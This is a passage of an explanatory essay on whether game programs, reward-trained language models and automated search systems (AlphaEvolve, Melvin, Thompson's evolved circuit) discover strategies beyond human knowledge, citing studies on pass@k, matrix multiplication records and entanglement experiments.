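Diplomacy is a board game in which players control European powers before the First World War, form alliances and reveal their moves simultaneously. In Gunboat Diplomacy, players can't talk, so they must infer each other's intentions from the moves. Meta's program Diplodocus often played Germany as a naval power, though Germany traditionally relies on armies. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Meta's Diplomacy research, told Dharna and colleagues that this is extremely unintuitive because fleets do little to defend Germany. The plan was to attack Scandinavia, and it depended on France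 leaving Germany's weak western border alone. Most people playing France did so because they didn't see a Germany with many fleets as a threat.

Zijlstra has adopted some of the program's ideas, such as pushing for easily defended areas when under attack, but he still won't play its full German opening. Although he suspects it would improve his average, he says experience teaches players not to commit so early, and he hates the thought of throwing away a game he might otherwise have done well in.

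This reluctance is not necessarily an error. Suppose a cautious opening always scores 30 points, while a committed one scores 80 half the time and nothing otherwise. A program trained to maximise its average score will choose the committed opening, which averages 40. A person who wants to avoid a humiliating loss may reasonably choose the cautious one. Some strategies that look non-human may differ from ours because the program was trained for a different goal, not because it has learned more about the game.

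The naval opening also relied on what French players believed. If they learned to attack as soon as they saw German fleets, the opening might stop working. Diplodocus had also learned partly from human play, so its strategies are only weak evidence that AI can find strategies with no human origin. Even so, the case helps explain why people may not use a strategy they could have found themselves. They can neglect it for decades because they considered it, or something that looks like it, and decided it was bad.

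### Whether strategies belong to the game

If people and programs keep finding the same strategies independently, those strategies may depend more on the game than on the player. The program M-FOS learned extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma about a decade after theorists published the strategy. This is a good example because the mathematics is short.

Suppose that each round gives both players 3 points if they cooperate and 1 point if they betray each other, while a lone betrayer gets 5 and the victim 0. An extortioner can choose its next move by the following probabilities:

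| What happened in the last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the opponent betrayed | 1/2 |
| Only the extortioner betrayed | 7/26 |
| Both betrayed | 0 |

Over a long match, the extortioner's average score will exceed 1 point by three times as much as the opponent's does, whatever the opponent does. An opponent who always cooperates averages about 1.91 points a round, and the extortioner about 3.73. An opponent who always betrays averages 1. An opponent that learns from its results will therefore tend to cooperate. Training against such learners rewards extortion, so a program could find the strategy whether or not anyone has written about it.

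The relation follows from the payoffs and the four probabilities, so it held before any theorist or program found it. But extortion, like the strategy with Germany's fleets, is worth using only against certain players. Two of these extortioners playing each other each end up with 1 point a round. The programs that arrived at tit-for-tat in 2018 played the same game, but each modelled how the other learned.

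AlphaGo Zero found human joseki (standard corner sequences) without seeing any, and Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, wrote that its new moves "echoed and surpassed" those of the AlphaGo that had started from human games. People had also anticipated some of what the programs did. In 1933, two young professionals, Kitani Minoru and Go Seigen, launched an opening style that players came to see as a revolution in favour of speed and the centre of the board (Rapley, 2025, *Shinfuseki*). John Fairbairn, a co-author of the game database that Shin and colleagues used, thinks AlphaGo's play fits the ideas of the former world champion Takemiya, whom few professionals followed (forum thread, *alphago self-analysis by fan hui*). One attachment that a leading professional had learned to regard as a makeshift dates from the 1930s and appears in more than 1,000 recorded games.

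Agreement between humans and machines is better evidence here than agreement between machines. KataGo's favorable evaluation of Move 37 is less independent than it looks, because its developers built on AlphaGo Zero's published methods. Players are also likely to converge less when several moves are about equally good, as they were at move 37, because the choice then depends on each player's habits.

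A strategy that belongs to the game can still be hard to find. Theorists knew the full rules of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has only two choices per round and four payoffs. They were publishing on tit-for-tat by 1981 but did not find extortion strategies until 2012.

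## Whether reward training takes language models beyond their human text

AlphaGo Zero could learn without human games partly because every game of Go has a winner, so even random play gives the system something to learn from. A language model that began by writing random characters would almost never produce a correct proof, so the verifier would have almost nothing to reward. Engineers therefore start from a base model trained on human text, which makes it hard to tell what the reward training adds.

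### The interpolation argument

Some argue that no training can add much, because a neural network learns by fitting a function to examples and so can only interpolate, or fill in between the examples it has seen. On this view, a model trained on human text could produce something between two human ideas, but nothing outside the range that human ideas cover.

"Between" has an exact meaning for numbers. A program trained on the prices of homes from 50 to 200 square metres interpolates when it prices a home of 120 square metres and extrapolates when it prices one of 400. If each example has two measurements, it can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper, and a new point lies between the examples if it falls inside a rubber band stretched around them. Mathematicians call this region the convex hull, and the definition works for any number of measurements.

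Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, found that almost no new input lies between the examples by this definition. They cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. When d is large, a new point almost certainly falls outside the examples' convex hull unless there are more than about 2^(d/2) ÷ d examples. That is roughly 11 trillion examples for 100 dimensions and 6 × 10²⁷ for 200.

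Real photographs behave similarly. A trained network summarised each image as 512 numbers. When Balestriero and colleagues kept only ten of these numbers, about 90% of new photographs fell inside the hull of a million training images, but only about 1% did when they kept 30.

So networks that handle new images well are extrapolating nearly all the time, and the argument fails if taken literally. But an input can fall outside the hull for trivial reasons. A photograph of a cat does so if one of its pixels is brighter than the same pixel in every training image, which hardly makes it a new idea. Balestriero and colleagues conclude only that the geometric definition is a poor guide to how well a network handles new inputs. It is an equally poor guide to whether a strategy is new. If "between" instead means "made out of the ideas in the examples", this is the recombination argument again, and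 its strength depends on how large the parts are.

### Outplaying the people it learned from

Imitation alone can make a model better than anyone it imitated. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained language models on the moves and results of chess games from the website Lichess, without giving them the rules. Three models learned from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The first two reached a rating of about 1500 when they nearly always played the move they gave the highest probability. The third did not surpass its players.

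Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the good move, while the other 60% split evenly among six blunders. A model that reproduces this mixture plays the good move 40% of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their idealised setting, such a model can never do better on average than the best player it learned from. But the good move is still the most common choice, so a model that always picks the most common choice plays it every time.

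A vote removes mistakes that differ from player to player but keeps the ones that most players share. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the third model failed to improve on its sources for this reason, since the stronger players' moves varied less. A vote among Go professionals before 2016 would have rejected Move 37, because hardly any of them would have played it. Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence that a model can produce solutions beyond a human expert.

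Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this effect skill denoising and distinguish it from skill selection and skill generalisation. Selection can give a model broader knowledge than any one person has, because different people know different things. Only generalisation would give it a skill that none of its sources had.

### Counting attempts

To find out what reward training adds, researchers compare a model before and after it using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. One attempt per problem isn't enough, because the trained model may score higher just because it more reliably solves problems that the earlier one solved occasionally.

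If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.001, this is 0.1% with one attempt, 9.5% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. If reward training only makes rare successes common, which researchers call sharpening, the trained model should solve more problems than the base model when k is small, and the base model should catch up as k grows. If training has added new strategies, the trained model should stay ahead.

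Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that base models caught up and usually went ahead. They tested models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. In one run, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 2,000 competition problems. Its scores on those same problems changed as follows:

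| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

On problems kept out of training, the 256-attempt score fell further, from 69.1% to 63.9%. Yue and colleagues also gave a base model and its trained version many attempts at the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, a hard American school contest. The base model solved 23 problems, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

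Training a model on correct answers can make it less likely to find some solutions. Suppose a model uses algebra on 90% of its attempts and a drawing on the other 10%. If algebra works on most of the training problems, reward training may reduce drawings to one attempt in 1,000. The model's average score rises, but on a problem that can be solved only with a drawing, its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts falls from near certainty to about 23%.

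Some of the base models' correct answers may be lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would solve about 63% of the problems within 1,000 attempts at each. Base models give more varied answers than trained ones, so they should get more answers right by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on the hardest AIME problems it had solved. Excluding one unclear case, they found valid reasoning for five of six problems. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a guess has almost no chance of passing every test. Luck probably inflates the base models' scores, but it doesn't fully account for the result.

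Yue and colleagues also claim that every reasoning path of the trained models already exists in the base models. The evidence for this is thinner. They collected 16 answers from the trained model to each of two AIME problems and found that the base model assigned those answers quite high probability. This shows that the trained model's writing on those two problems resembled what the base model tends to produce.

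Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, built a model with a billion parameters from scratch and applied reward training at various stages. When they applied it directly to the base model, the model's scores on school arithmetic problems rose both with one attempt and with 32. The 32-attempt score fell only when they had first trained the model to imitate worked solutions. They conclude that this imitation stage, rather than the reward, narrows what a model can do.

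That can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also skipped the imitation stage in their mathematics experiments, and the base models still overtook the reward-trained ones. The number of attempts may matter more. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, while Yue and colleagues went up to 1,024, and a weak base model may need hundreds to catch up.

### ProRL and the solutions it lost

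The best-known evidence on the other side comes from ProRL, a 2025 project that gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model unusually long reward training. Its developers reported that the model had learned to solve puzzles it did badly on before the training. Four of them then joined Wu, Xuan and colleagues on *The Invisible Leash?* (2025), which checked question by question what ProRL had gained and lost.

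Each model had between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question, depending on the task. Of 3,404 questions, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that its starting model never solved, and failed on 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. Both models solved 2,388. A model that solves a question about once in several thousand attempts can miss it by chance, but chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses.

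Much of ProRL's apparent progress was greater reliability. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, it succeeded on 96% of first attempts, compared with 12% for its starting model, but both solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and 30% with 1,024, while the starting model went from 4% to 40%.

ProRL kept its lead on three kinds of puzzle, including a graph-colouring task with 20 points, up to the largest number of attempts that Wu and colleagues tried. So reward training can let a model solve problems that it couldn't solve in practice before. In these experiments it rarely did, and the trained models usually lost more solutions than they gained.

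The AIME comparison in the same study deserves less weight because random guessing, with 8,192 attempts per problem, would be expected to solve more than 99% of the problems. With that many attempts, the starting model solved 93% of the 2024 problems and ProRL solved 83%.

### What "could already do it" means

A common summary of these results, that the base model could already do whatever the trained model does, can be true without being informative. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability above zero. Unless the sampling settings cut off unlikely tokens, every finite text has some chance of appearing, including proofs of theorems that nobody has thought of. Yue and colleagues admit that even a program that picks tokens at random would hit on a correct solution after an astronomical number of attempts.

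Suppose a solution is 1,000 tokens long and the model gives its tokens a geometric mean probability of 0.9. The probability of the whole text is then 0.9^1000, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. A billion computers that each wrote a billion solutions a second would need about 10²⁰ years to produce it once. If the mean rises to 0.99, the probability becomes about 1 in 23,000, and a laboratory can easily generate enough samples to find the solution. So a small change in the probability of each token can determine whether the model ever writes the solution.

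The same arithmetic can also mislead in the other direction, by making a problem that a model can solve look out of reach. Wu and colleagues took some AIME problems that ProRL's starting model had solved and measured the probability that model assigned to solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. The average was about 0.81 per token, which would give any particular 1,000-token text a probability of around 10⁻⁹³. The starting model had still solved the problems in its own words, because a correct solution can be written in a huge number of ways and the chance of producing one of them is the sum of all their probabilities.

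A claim that a base model could already solve a problem is meaningful only if it specifies a number of attempts. Knowing the probability of one text, or only that it is above zero, isn't enough to tell what a model can do. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) accordingly defines training as eliciting a capability if it makes behaviour within the model's practical reach more reliable, and as creating one if it extends that reach. By this definition, raising a solution's chance from 10⁻⁴⁶ to one in ten is creation, even though the base model already gave it some probability.

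### Getting past the first success

Much of the disagreement comes from what happens when every attempt fails. A common training method, GRPO, has the model write a group of solutions to each problem. Each solution's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the spread (standard deviation) of the group's rewards. If one solution in eight is correct, it scores about +2.65 and the others about −0.38, so the model shifts towards the correct one. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same difficulty arises in the counter game, where reward can't strengthen an opening that the program never tries.

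A small experiment in *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) shows how much reward training depends on a first success. Qu taught three small language models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 27415 into 74152 and then into 04152. All three models could do each operation alone almost perfectly. On 150 test problems that mixed the two, none succeeded once in 64 attempts.

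Qu then gave each model the same reward training on mixed problems. Two of them, both from the Qwen family, still scored zero. The third, Google's Gemma-3-1B, went from zero to 48% with one attempt. According to the training logs, Gemma had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each before the reward training, so there were a few correct answers to reinforce. When Qu first showed a Qwen model 100 worked examples of mixed problems, it solved 6% of the test problems with one attempt, and reward training raised this to 45%. Its 64-attempt score also rose, from 18% to 48%, so reward training had done more than make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve within 64 attempts.

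This may explain why other experiments on combining skills disagree. Qu cites work by Yuan and colleagues in which models that knew two functions separately learned through reward to apply them in sequence. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports the opposite for chains of algebra problems. Models that had seen worked two-part chains learned through reward to handle chains of three to five parts, but models that had seen only single problems did not improve at all. Both results would be expected if Yuan's models occasionally combined the functions by accident and the models that had seen only single problems never combined them. Practising combined tasks also seems to help more than practising single skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that reward on combined tasks also improved the single skills, whereas training on single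 skills may not be enough for combining them.

Trainers can supply the missing first success in several ways. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for problems that a model almost never solved, showed it a stronger model's solutions to 20 of them, then returned to reward training. They repeated this three times. On average across five models, ordinary reward training lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 0.5 percentage points, while their method raised it by 9.8. Of the 538 test problems that the starting models had failed to solve in 256 attempts, 226 became solvable.

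Some of the starting scores look too low, however. Random guessing would solve about 23% of AIME problems in 256 attempts, but one of the starting models solved only 10% of the 2025 set. A model can do worse than guessing if it keeps repeating the same wrong answers or often fails to give an answer. Part of the improvement may therefore come from learning to give an answer. Since the decisive hints came from another language model, the experiment also provides little evidence on whether reward training alone can find a strategy.

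In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a programming language based on Manufactoria, an old browser game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tapes they carry. A typical task is to accept every robot whose tape contains a given sequence of colours. They gave a Qwen model with four billion parameters these tasks without solutions. It did not fully solve any test problem in 128 attempts, and ordinary reward training made no progress.

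Sun and colleagues then gave the model partial credit for each test case that its program passed. This soon stopped helping, but by then the model occasionally wrote a fully correct program, so they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose sharply until the model solved the whole test set.

This is the clearest case among these experiments of a language model learning, from reward alone, to do something its starting model would practically never have done. It resembles self-play in the counter game, where each small success makes the next one more likely. But the puzzles work much like finite automata, simple machines that computer scientists have studied for decades, so the model's method was probably an old one in an unfamiliar notation. The researchers also had to decide what would earn partial credit, which is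 easy for a program with many test cases but much harder for a half-finished proof.

Image generators show a similar effect. According to *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026), on each of 31 prompts, one model failed all 32 attempts to place two objects as requested. After reward training, it succeeded 93% of the time. Thirty-two attempts are too few to rule out rare successes, since a model that succeeds once in 100 attempts will fail all 32 about 72% of the time. But even choosing the best of 128 images from the original model did not match the trained model's performance.

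Models do much worse when a test problem calls for a method that the training problems did not. In *OMEGA* (2025), reward training improved models on familiar kinds of mathematics, but their accuracy stayed near zero in most settings where they had to find a new approach. Sun and colleagues found the same weakness when models wrote programs to simulate bouncing balls. The models did fairly well on harder or combined versions of the problems they had practised, but poorly on starting positions that make a ball repeat its path forever.

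These failures of transfer suggest that training a model on one kind of problem won't usually give it a new method for another. They don't show that reward could never have led the models to the right method, because the models had earned no reward on the new kind of problem.

None of these experiments could have found a strategy missing from the human record, because the researchers chose problems whose answers they could check and usually already knew. The experiments can show whether reward training takes a model beyond what its base model can do in practice. It sometimes does, if the model occasionally succeeds or earns credit for partial progress. In Qu's experiment, the model went beyond its base model by combining skills it already had, so the result was still a recombination. The models were also small, with at most 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence of how AI systems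 proved open problems in 2026, when no human text contained the solutions.

### Learning from experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton argue in their 2025 essay *The Era of Experience* that human data limits what AI systems can learn, because it doesn't contain theorems and technologies that nobody has discovered yet. They want AI agents to learn mainly from long streams of their own actions and from rewards that depend on what happens in the world. They note that a system trained to imitate human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem through spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago through Newton's mechanics. To get further, either system would have to make predictions, act and observe the results.

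They are largely right about imitation. The chess models show that a model can outplay every individual whose games it learned from, but voting does not remove the mistakes that everyone shares. It is less certain that experience will take a language model beyond the limits of imitation. Silver's best evidence comes from games, and Dharna and colleagues rely on similar cases when they conclude that reward-driven systems can invent new knowledge.

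Yue and colleagues think training a language model differs from training a Go program. There are far more possible texts than possible moves in Go, so a language model needs its training on human text to earn any reward. That training also keeps its attempts close to what people would write, and most attempts that stray are nonsense and earn no reward. Much like Silver and Sutton, they recommend richer interaction, in which a model acts, gets feedback and tries again. Their results are evidence that short training runs with one verdict per answer don't take models beyond their human text, but they don't show what longer interaction would do.

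Silver and Sutton's example of the ancient reasoner also suggests a cleaner experiment. Current models are trained on so much text that researchers can seldom be sure a solution, or something close to it, was not already there. The models trained only on historical texts that Spektrum described avoid this problem, provided that no later text was included by mistake. To isolate the effect of reward, researchers would need to take two copies of such a model, give only one reward training, and compare how often, over many attempts, each reached discoveries made after the texts were written.

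This would be easier to try in mathematics than in physics, because a proof checker could supply the reward. A model that knew only the mathematics of 1930 could attempt theorems that people proved in the following decades. But somebody would have to teach it Lean first, and Lean's libraries are full of modern definitions, which may contain the very ideas the model is supposed to find. There is also much less old text than new, so if the model failed, it might be only because it had read too little.

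## Algorithms and experiments found by automated search

Some search programs, including many evolutionary ones, start without human text or human games. Any human strategy in their results must have come from the search space (the candidates that people allow), the score or the starting point, so it is easier to trace than an idea in a language model.

### Seven multiplications instead of eight

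Matrix multiplication is one of the best-studied targets for such programs. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly, for example to draw graphics and run neural networks. If one matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d) and another has rows (e, f) and (g, h), the four entries of their product are ae + bg, af + bh, ce + dg and cf + dh. The schoolbook method therefore needs eight multiplications.

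In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, which Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026), in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication*, write out in full. In the letters used here, the seven products are:

- p1 = (a + d)(e + h)
- p2 = (c + d)e
- p3 = a(f − h)
- p4 = d(g − e)
- p5 = (a + b)h
- p6 = (c − a)(e + f)
- p7 = (b − d)(g + h)

The four entries are then p1 + p4 − p5 + p7, p3 + p5, p2 + p4, and p1 − p2 + p3 + p6. The second is the easiest to check, because p3 + p5 is af − ah + ah + bh and the middle terms cancel.

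Strassen's method needs more additions than the schoolbook method, so it offers no worthwhile saving on a single pair of small matrices. It becomes useful for larger matrices because the letters can stand for blocks of numbers. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 grid of 2 × 2 blocks, so the method needs seven block products with seven multiplications each, or 49 multiplications instead of 64. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, the method can be applied at ten nested levels, which reduces the number of multiplications from about 1.07 billion to 282 million.

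Nesting works only if every product keeps the first matrix's entries on the left. Blocks are themselves matrices, and for matrices XY usually differs from YX, so a method that swaps the order in any product fails on blocks even if it works on plain numbers. This restriction matters when deciding who found what first.

### AlphaTensor's game

Any method that can be nested amounts to a table of coefficients, which specify what to add up before each multiplication and how to combine the products afterward. A method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications has 2,304 coefficients, which must satisfy 4,096 equations. A computer can check a table almost instantly, but the equations provide little guidance for finding a valid one.

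In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor treated the problem as a single-player game. Each move adds one multiplication to the method, and the goal is to complete the matrix product in as few moves as possible. AlphaTensor learned to play by reinforcement learning. *Matrix multiplication update*, a blog post on the result, reports that it found many 49-multiplication methods that are not equivalent to each other. It also found a method with 47 multiplications, but this works only in arithmetic where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. Some terms can cancel in that system that would not cancel in ordinary arithmetic.

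The 47-multiplication method for 4 × 4 matrices no longer looks hard to find. *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F₂* (2026) describes a search program that starts from the schoolbook method and moves from one valid method to another. At its best setting, it got from 64 multiplications to 47 in 2.6 seconds on average. The same program, left running unattended, found a 7 × 7 method with 245 multiplications, and its developers did not record the settings that produced it. People had to invent a good way to search, but once they had it, finding the method took little computing time.

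### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaTensor left Strassen's 49 standing for ordinary numbers. In 2025 Google DeepMind announced a method with 48, found by a system that combines evolutionary search with language models. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop that runs as follows:

1. The user supplies a scoring program and a complete starting program, which can be very crude, with markers around the parts that may change.
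2. AlphaEvolve picks a parent program from its database and puts it in a prompt, along with other programs that have done well and their scores.
3. A language model writes edits to the parent, each consisting of a passage to find and the text to put in its place. A fast model supplies many suggestions, and a stronger one supplies occasional better ones.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the new program, often on easy tests first so that it can drop bad candidates early.
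5. It stores the new program with its score and returns to step 2. The database keeps programs that differ from each other as well as the best ones, so that the search doesn't settle on one idea too soon.

For matrix multiplication, the programs in the database search for multiplication methods and are not themselves methods. The researchers started AlphaEvolve with a standard search program, which fills the table with random coefficients and gradually adjusts them to reduce the error in the equations. Programs scored higher for finding methods with fewer multiplications and for doing so from many different random starts.

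Fifteen rounds of edits produced a much better searcher. The edits added random noise to the coefficients, sometimes replaced a few of them, penalised large values, and introduced a pull towards whole and half numbers that strengthens as the search goes on. Most of these techniques are familiar from training neural networks. The searcher is therefore a recombination of human ideas, since the language models' training data covered such techniques and the researchers' prompt asked for near-whole numbers.

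The coefficients of AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method, however, came from a numerical search that started with random values, and nobody can trace them to an earlier human method. People supplied the form of the table of coefficients and the equations it has to satisfy, but these define the problem, much as the rules of Go do. So AlphaEvolve seems to have used a human-style search to find a method that wasn't derived from human ones, a possibility that the argument about recombination overlooks.

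People still contributed more than the automated loop suggests. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. Novikov and colleagues also improved some of their results for other matrix sizes by putting their own ideas into the starting program, though they did not need to do this for the 4 × 4 result.

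### Who had 48 first

Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve was the first to find a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices using 48 scalar multiplications, and they present this as the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm in 56 years. Readers soon pointed out that a method using 48 multiplications had existed long before AlphaEvolve.

Shmuel Winograd had reached 48 multiplications for a 4 × 4 matrix product in the 1960s. He used the fact that, for a row (a, b) and a column (e, g), the entry ae + bg equals (a + g)(b + e) − ab − eg. This takes three multiplications instead of two, but ab depends only on the row and eg only on the column, so each can be reused for every entry in that row or column. In a 4 × 4 product, each of the 16 entries is the sum of two such pairs and needs two multiplications of its own, for a total of 32. The four rows and four columns need two each, which adds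 16 and brings the total to 48. In 1970 Abraham Waksman got down to 46 for numbers that can be halved, and a later method by Rosowski removed the need for halving, according to *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, a post on a mathematics software forum.

These methods don't refute DeepMind's claim, because Winograd's identity holds only if gb equals bg. It therefore fails when the entries are blocks, so it cannot be nested. Novikov and colleagues mention in a footnote that methods of this kind exist. The methods do make the headline less impressive, because a person working by hand had already found a 4 × 4 method with 48 multiplications. AlphaEvolve's method is better because it also works when gb and bg differ.

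A paper by Igor Kaporin from November 2024, six months before AlphaEvolve, is a more serious problem for the claim. Moran and colleagues credit it with a 48-multiplication method for complex numbers that does meet the stricter conditions. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*, also note that Kaporin had announced a similar result earlier. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* still credits AlphaEvolve with being first.

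However, the two methods are different. Mathematicians treat two methods as equivalent if a change of coordinates turns one into the other. In June 2025, Dumas and Pernet's *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* presented a change of coordinates that removes the complex numbers from AlphaEvolve's method, leaving only fractions. Moran and colleagues then proved that no change of coordinates does this for Kaporin's method. One would exist if the two methods were equivalent.

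AlphaEvolve's method was therefore new, but it was not the first nestable method with 48 multiplications. Kaporin had already found one using nonlinear least squares, a standard numerical technique. This suggests that people with ordinary tools could find such a method, although no one would find one by hand. Both results can probably be called machine discoveries, made with different amounts of human steering.

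### The exponent in 2026

Theorists care more about how the number of operations grows with matrix size than about 4 × 4 matrices in particular. They write this growth as n to the power ω, where n is the number of rows, and try to find the smallest possible ω. Nesting Strassen's method gives about 2.807, and nesting a 4 × 4 method with 48 multiplications gives about 2.792. By 1990 theorists already had 2.3755, using constructions that are faster only for astronomically large matrices.

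Every improvement to the matrix multiplication exponent in the past four decades had refined one technique, the laser method. Its latest version turns the search for a better exponent into an optimisation problem in which any valid set of parameter values proves a bound. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) rewrote the problem to handle about 7 million parameters instead of 25,000. They lowered the record by about 0.000097 with their own optimiser. They then let AlphaEvolve modify that optimiser, which brought the total reduction to 0.000162 and the bound to 2.371177.

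The credit is unusually easy to divide here, because AlphaEvolve contributed about 40% of the gain and people contributed the rest. People also built the framework in which both searched. On 6 October 2026, Zadeh (2026), in *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization*, lowered the record slightly, to 2.371159, by adapting established optimisation tools. So AlphaEvolve's share of the August record was probably within human reach too, though Zadeh built on Dupont and colleagues' formulation.

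On the same day, by coincidence, OpenAI released a proof that lowered the exponent to 9/4. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI followed in November with a proof that no lower exponent is possible. The drop from Zadeh's figure to 9/4 is about 28 times as large as all the progress between 1990 and that day. An optimiser that adjusts parameters within a fixed framework can do no better than the best bound the framework allows, and years of such work had lowered the exponent far less than the new proof did.

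### Krenn's impossible experiment

Automated search in physics has produced a general idea that people could reuse, which the matrix programs have not. Around 2014 Mario Krenn, then a doctoral student in Vienna, wrote a program called Melvin to design experiments with entangled photons. Entangled particles show correlations that the separate properties of each particle cannot explain. Krenn's group had tried and failed to work out by hand how to create a complicated form of entanglement among several photons.

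Melvin had a virtual toolbox of standard parts, such as crystals that emit photon pairs, mirrors, beam splitters and holograms. It combined parts at random, calculated the resulting quantum state and compared it with the target. When an arrangement worked, the program removed unnecessary parts and could save the result as a new part for later attempts. Saving new parts slightly enlarged the search space, as a new technique does for a mathematician.

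One of the program's designs looked so wrong that Krenn first suspected a bug. When the physicists worked through it, they found that it relied on a trick from the early 1990s, which people had demonstrated in much simpler experiments but had not thought to use in this way. Dharna and colleagues cite the design as a case of a program proposing experiments that people dismissed as impossible and later validated.

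The simplest version uses two crystals in a row, neither of which produces entangled photons on its own. The laser is weak enough that at most one crystal emits a pair of photons at a time. The physicists align the crystals so that photons from the first pass through the second and leave along exactly the same paths as the second crystal's own photons. Between the crystals, a device changes both photons from state 0 to state 1, so a pair from the first crystal arrives as 11 and a pair from the second as 00. Since nothing in the outgoing light reveals which crystal made the pair, the photons are in a quantum combination of 00 and 11, which means they are entangled.

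Krenn and his colleagues published the principle in 2017 as "entanglement by path identity", and wrote that they had discovered it by analysing a computer's output. They soon saw that such experiments can be drawn as networks, with a point for each detector and a line for each crystal. Each way that all the detectors can fire together corresponds to a set of lines that touches every point exactly once. Physicists could then use theorems about networks to work out which experiments are possible.

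Credit is shared differently here than it is for AlphaEvolve. People chose Melvin's toolbox, which is a larger contribution than a set of rules because each part is an invention with known uses. Melvin found an arrangement without copying any earlier experiment, but it had no concept of path identity and did not need one to pass its test. The physicists who read the result supplied the concept, in Asvin G.'s explicit sense of something that makes a new kind of step possible. Without them, Melvin's output would have been one strange design that worked. The matrix methods have so far stayed closer to producing results of that kind. Epoch AI lists as a risk that someone could beat 48 with more computing power alone and learn no mathematics from it.

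### Thompson's circuit

The strongest candidate for a design not derived from human ones is much older. In the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex used evolutionary search to design a circuit that tells a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. He used a chip whose internal connections can be set by software, and the search configured a 10 × 10 corner of its cells. A string of 1,800 bits described each circuit, allowing about 10⁵⁴² possible circuits. The search started from 50 random ones.

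Engineers normally give such a chip a clock, a regular pulse that keeps its parts in step and lets a designer treat every signal as a clean 0 or 1. Thompson left out the clock. He also took the unusual step of scoring each circuit on the real chip instead of in a simulator. These conditions made the task awkward, because the cells respond within billionths of a second, while a cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second.

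After a few thousand generations, the search produced a circuit that separated the tones almost perfectly using fewer than 40 of the cells. A few of those cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them at a fixed value. They apparently influenced their neighbours through some physical side effect, perhaps via the shared power supply. The circuit also did worse when he moved it to another part of the same chip, and it worked only over a temperature range of about ten degrees.

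No engineer would have designed this circuit, because engineers choose parts and rules to keep stray physical interactions out. The search started without human circuits or any information about these interactions. People already knew that chips have them, and had built timing circuits for decades, so the physics was familiar. That does not make the strategy human, and the way the circuit uses the physics has no known human source.

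Thompson's main contribution was to leave part of the search space undescribed. Melvin could find only what follows from the optics its programmer had written down, and a matrix search could find only what satisfies the equations. A search on real hardware can also use any physical effect in that hardware, including effects nobody has listed, which is one reason to worry about exploits. In this case, that freedom led to a circuit that depends on one corner of one chip at room temperature. The circuit barely counts as a strategy, because a strategy has to be reusable.

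## Where the ideas in landmark AI proofs came from

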